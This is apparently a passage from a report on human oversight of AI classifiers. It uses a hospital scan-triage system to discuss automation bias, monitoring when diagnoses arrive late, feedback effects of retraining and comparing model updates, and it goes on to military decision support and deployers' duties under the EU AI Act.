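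Warnings about AI errors have helped people avoid them in some experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by their predominant colour. The simulated AI misclassified every sample of one kind, 10 of the 60. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. The students who had read neither later gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, so knowing roughly how often a system fails does not stop people from following it.

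A general warning that AI can be wrong also reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, with 243 people, it made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the critical samples and unwarned participants on 35%, compared with only 4% for people working without AI. The hospital should not rely on wording to prevent errors, but it should still tell its radiologists that the system misses one urgent scan in ten, rather than that it catches 90%, because doing so takes no extra effort.

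The evidence for explanations is weaker. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved on average because most of the advice was right, but they got no better at recognising wrong advice. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although it was right 75% of the time in either case. Showing people that all ten models in an ensemble flag a scan could also make them more likely to follow the advice, even when the models share an error. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that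 people shown explanations were more confident than those shown only the prediction, but no more accurate.

Showing the system's confidence has not clearly helped either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers. A displayed score can help only if it is calibrated on the hospital's own patients, and the hospital still has to check that readers use it.

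Estimates of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's suggestions, vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists, who were often reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment.

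The software can be worth having even where wrong advice does harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold is 42%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so the hospital should repeat it with errors weighted by how serious it considers them, using archived scans that its radiologists read with and without the software's flags.

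### Monitoring when outcomes are late or missing

Many operators learn the true class only of the cases their classifier flags. A bank, for example, may investigate only flagged payments. Suppose a classifier flags 59 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of the flags turn out to be right. If there were 20 positive cases, sensitivity has fallen to 50%, but if there were only 11, the classifier still catches about nine in ten. The operator cannot tell from the flags which is true, because both situations produce 10 correct flags and 49 false alarms.

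The hospital is better able to find the classifier's misses because radiologists read every scan, but they can overlook a faint bleed, especially without a flag. It therefore needs a second reading of a random sample of unflagged scans. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans are urgent, and the classifier catches 180 and misses 20. A random tenth of the unflagged scans would contain about two of the misses. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 20 misses and a sensitivity of 90%.

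Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none. The hospital can get a better estimate with the same effort by rereading every scan scored just below the threshold and a smaller random share of the rest. It should then weight each miss by the inverse of that scan's chance of selection. As in the label audit, the second readers should not see the flags.

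A classifier's recent results look too good when some of its missed cases are discovered late. Suppose 100 urgent patients had scans in March, and the classifier failed to flag ten of them. Radiologists recognise six of the ten within days, and the other four patients return with worse symptoms in April or May. At the end of March the hospital knows of 96 urgent cases and calculates a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 90%. If it then compares March with January, whose late cases are already known, the classifier seems to have improved. The hospital should compare months only after equal follow-up, for example 90 days after each scan.

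In the meantime it can count how many eligible scans receive a score and run the tests for distribution shift described earlier, which need no diagnoses.

### How acting on flags biases the next training set

The supplier may train its next version on scans from hospitals that use the current one, with the radiologists' reports as labels. Suppose the radiologists confirm nearly all the flagged bleeds but overlook a quarter of the unflagged ones, which then enter the training set as "not urgent". The new version then gives a group of scans a score of 0.09, below the hospital's threshold, although their true chance of being urgent is 12%. It continues to miss these patients, and the overlooked bleeds don't appear as errors in its training data.

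When a classifier predicts a future event, successful treatment can also distort the labels. Suppose a sepsis model flags a group of patients with a 40% risk, and early antibiotics cut the risk to 20%. The records now show a 20% risk. A model retrained on them gives these patients a score of 20%, and if the alert threshold is 30%, doctors no longer get an alert. Without the early antibiotics, the risk returns to 40%.

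Switching the system off before collecting labels may not remove its influence on them. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants who had worked with an AI then classified samples without it. Those who had not been warned made errors on 24% of the kind of sample the AI had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. The difference between warned and unwarned participants was not statistically clear.

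With every scan, the hospital should therefore store the classifier's score and version, the flag, and what the reader had seen. Scans that second readers assessed without seeing the flags are the most valuable for retraining, particularly if those readers do not use the system every day. The supplier can then compare their labels with those of readers who saw the flags, and estimate how much the flags influenced the reports.

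### Comparing an update with the old version

An updated classifier can be more accurate overall and still get cases wrong that the old version got right. Training reduces the average loss, and ordinary loss functions don't reward keeping earlier correct decisions. Each training step changes weights that the classifier uses to score many scans, so an improvement for one group can move another group's scores across the threshold. Retraining with a different random seed changes some decisions even when everything else stays the same.

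Suppose the hospital runs both versions on the same 10,000 stored scans, 200 of them urgent (invented numbers):

| | Urgent scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 170 | 9,218 |
| Only the old version right | 10 | 92 |
| Only the new version right | 12 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 300 |

Accuracy rises from 94.9% to 95.9%. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the total loss falls from 670 to 554. Nearly all of this improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On urgent scans, a split of 12 to 10 could easily be due to chance, so the hospital has no good evidence that the new version finds more urgent scans.

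A radiologist should look at the ten urgent scans that only the old version caught. If eight of them show small bleeds in patients over 80, the update has probably made the classifier worse for that group, and the hospital could ask for a lower threshold for those patients or delay the update. Running both versions and flagging every scan that either one flags would reduce the misses to eight but produce 582 false alarms. By the hospital's weighting of misses and false alarms, the total loss would be 654, which is higher than for the new version alone.

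As with a change of optimiser, the hospital should also compare the 304 changed decisions with the number that change when the supplier retrains the old version with only a new seed. After the test on stored scans, the new version can score arriving scans for a few weeks while staff still see only the old version's flags. This would reveal faults in the connection to the hospital's systems that the test on stored scans may miss.

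Radiologists who have used the old version of a classifier for a year have learned which kinds of cases it gets wrong, and may check those more carefully. The new version fails on different ones, so the radiologists need to see examples of the changed decisions before it is put into use.

### Military decision support

Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, suggest targets and rank courses of action, often with less time and worse data than a hospital has. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems, on the assumption that a person remains in control. They consider that assumption flawed.

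*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises commanders on when to rely on AI systems. Data on combat are scarce, opponents try to deceive sensors, and a question such as what the enemy will do has no certain answer, however good the model. The report therefore recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use a system, based on the risk. Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly. Each unit should also have a responsible AI officer who records flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents.

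Stadelmann and colleagues derive similar advice from the statistical nature of machine learning, summarised as GUARD: governance, upholding human dignity, anticipating error, retaining human agency and documenting accountability. Their most useful additions apply to individual decisions. Before acting on a high-consequence output, the operator writes one sentence giving reasons beyond the output itself. A short check establishes whether conditions have changed, for example through missing data or time pressure. If they have, the next step is closer verification, a second review or a delay. For designated outputs, someone must test an alternative hypothesis, cross-check the result or call in a second reviewer.

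In one hypothetical example, a system confidently ranks a site as hostile because it matches a pattern from earlier conflicts, but that pattern has come to indicate civilian logistics since the training data were collected. A certified operator who only confirms that the pattern is present would approve the target, while one who has to give an independent reason might not.

Neither set of recommendations comes with a trial showing that it reduces errors. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can do harm when people lack the time or knowledge to check, and that people sometimes override correct outputs. They propose joint training exercises to find out when this happens. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that the need for speed may make officers especially prone to automation bias. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent,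 though there were few cases. Time pressure may have made the errors more severe.

Supporters of military AI can reply that people make mistakes too. Tired and frightened staff misidentify targets, and even Stadelmann and colleagues accept that a model may do better than the average person. Staff using the system should therefore be compared with the procedure it replaces, not with perfection. The same applies to the hospital. Clinicians in the respiratory experiment made the correct decision only 62% of the time without AI.

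A fair comparison between an AI classifier and the procedure it replaces has to include the number of decisions as well as the error rate. If a military staff assesses 20 sites a day and misjudges 10% of them, it makes two errors a day. If it assesses 200 with AI and misjudges 5%, it makes ten, even though the error rate has halved. Every unit that uses the same model can also make the same mistake on the same day, which is less likely when separate staffs make their own assessments. The comparison also requires knowing how often the old procedure failed. Hospitals can find this out from later diagnoses, but after a strike, reliable evidence about who was at the site may never become available, and then no one can show which procedure is safer.

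### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. For high-risk civilian systems, it gives duties to the supplier, which it calls the provider, and to the hospital, which it calls the deployer. Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the dates are:

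| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The hospital's classifier is a medical device, which suggests that the August 2028 date applies. But Annex III also mentions triage systems for emergency patients, so the hospital should get legal advice on whether the earlier date applies instead. Laws on medical devices and data protection apply whichever date is correct.

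Under Article 10, the provider's training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, which is a difficulty for a classifier trained at trauma centres and sold to general emergency departments. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after the sale.

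The hospital's own duties are mainly in Article 26. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is long enough for a 90-day follow-up but too short to compare one year with the next, so the hospital should keep the logs for longer where data protection law allows.

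Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Vicente and Matute object more generally that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision.

The European Union may also relax some of the provider's duties where medical device laws already give equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a classifier on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A large enough update could therefore bring an old system under the Act, so the hospital should ask the supplier whether each update counts as a significant design change.
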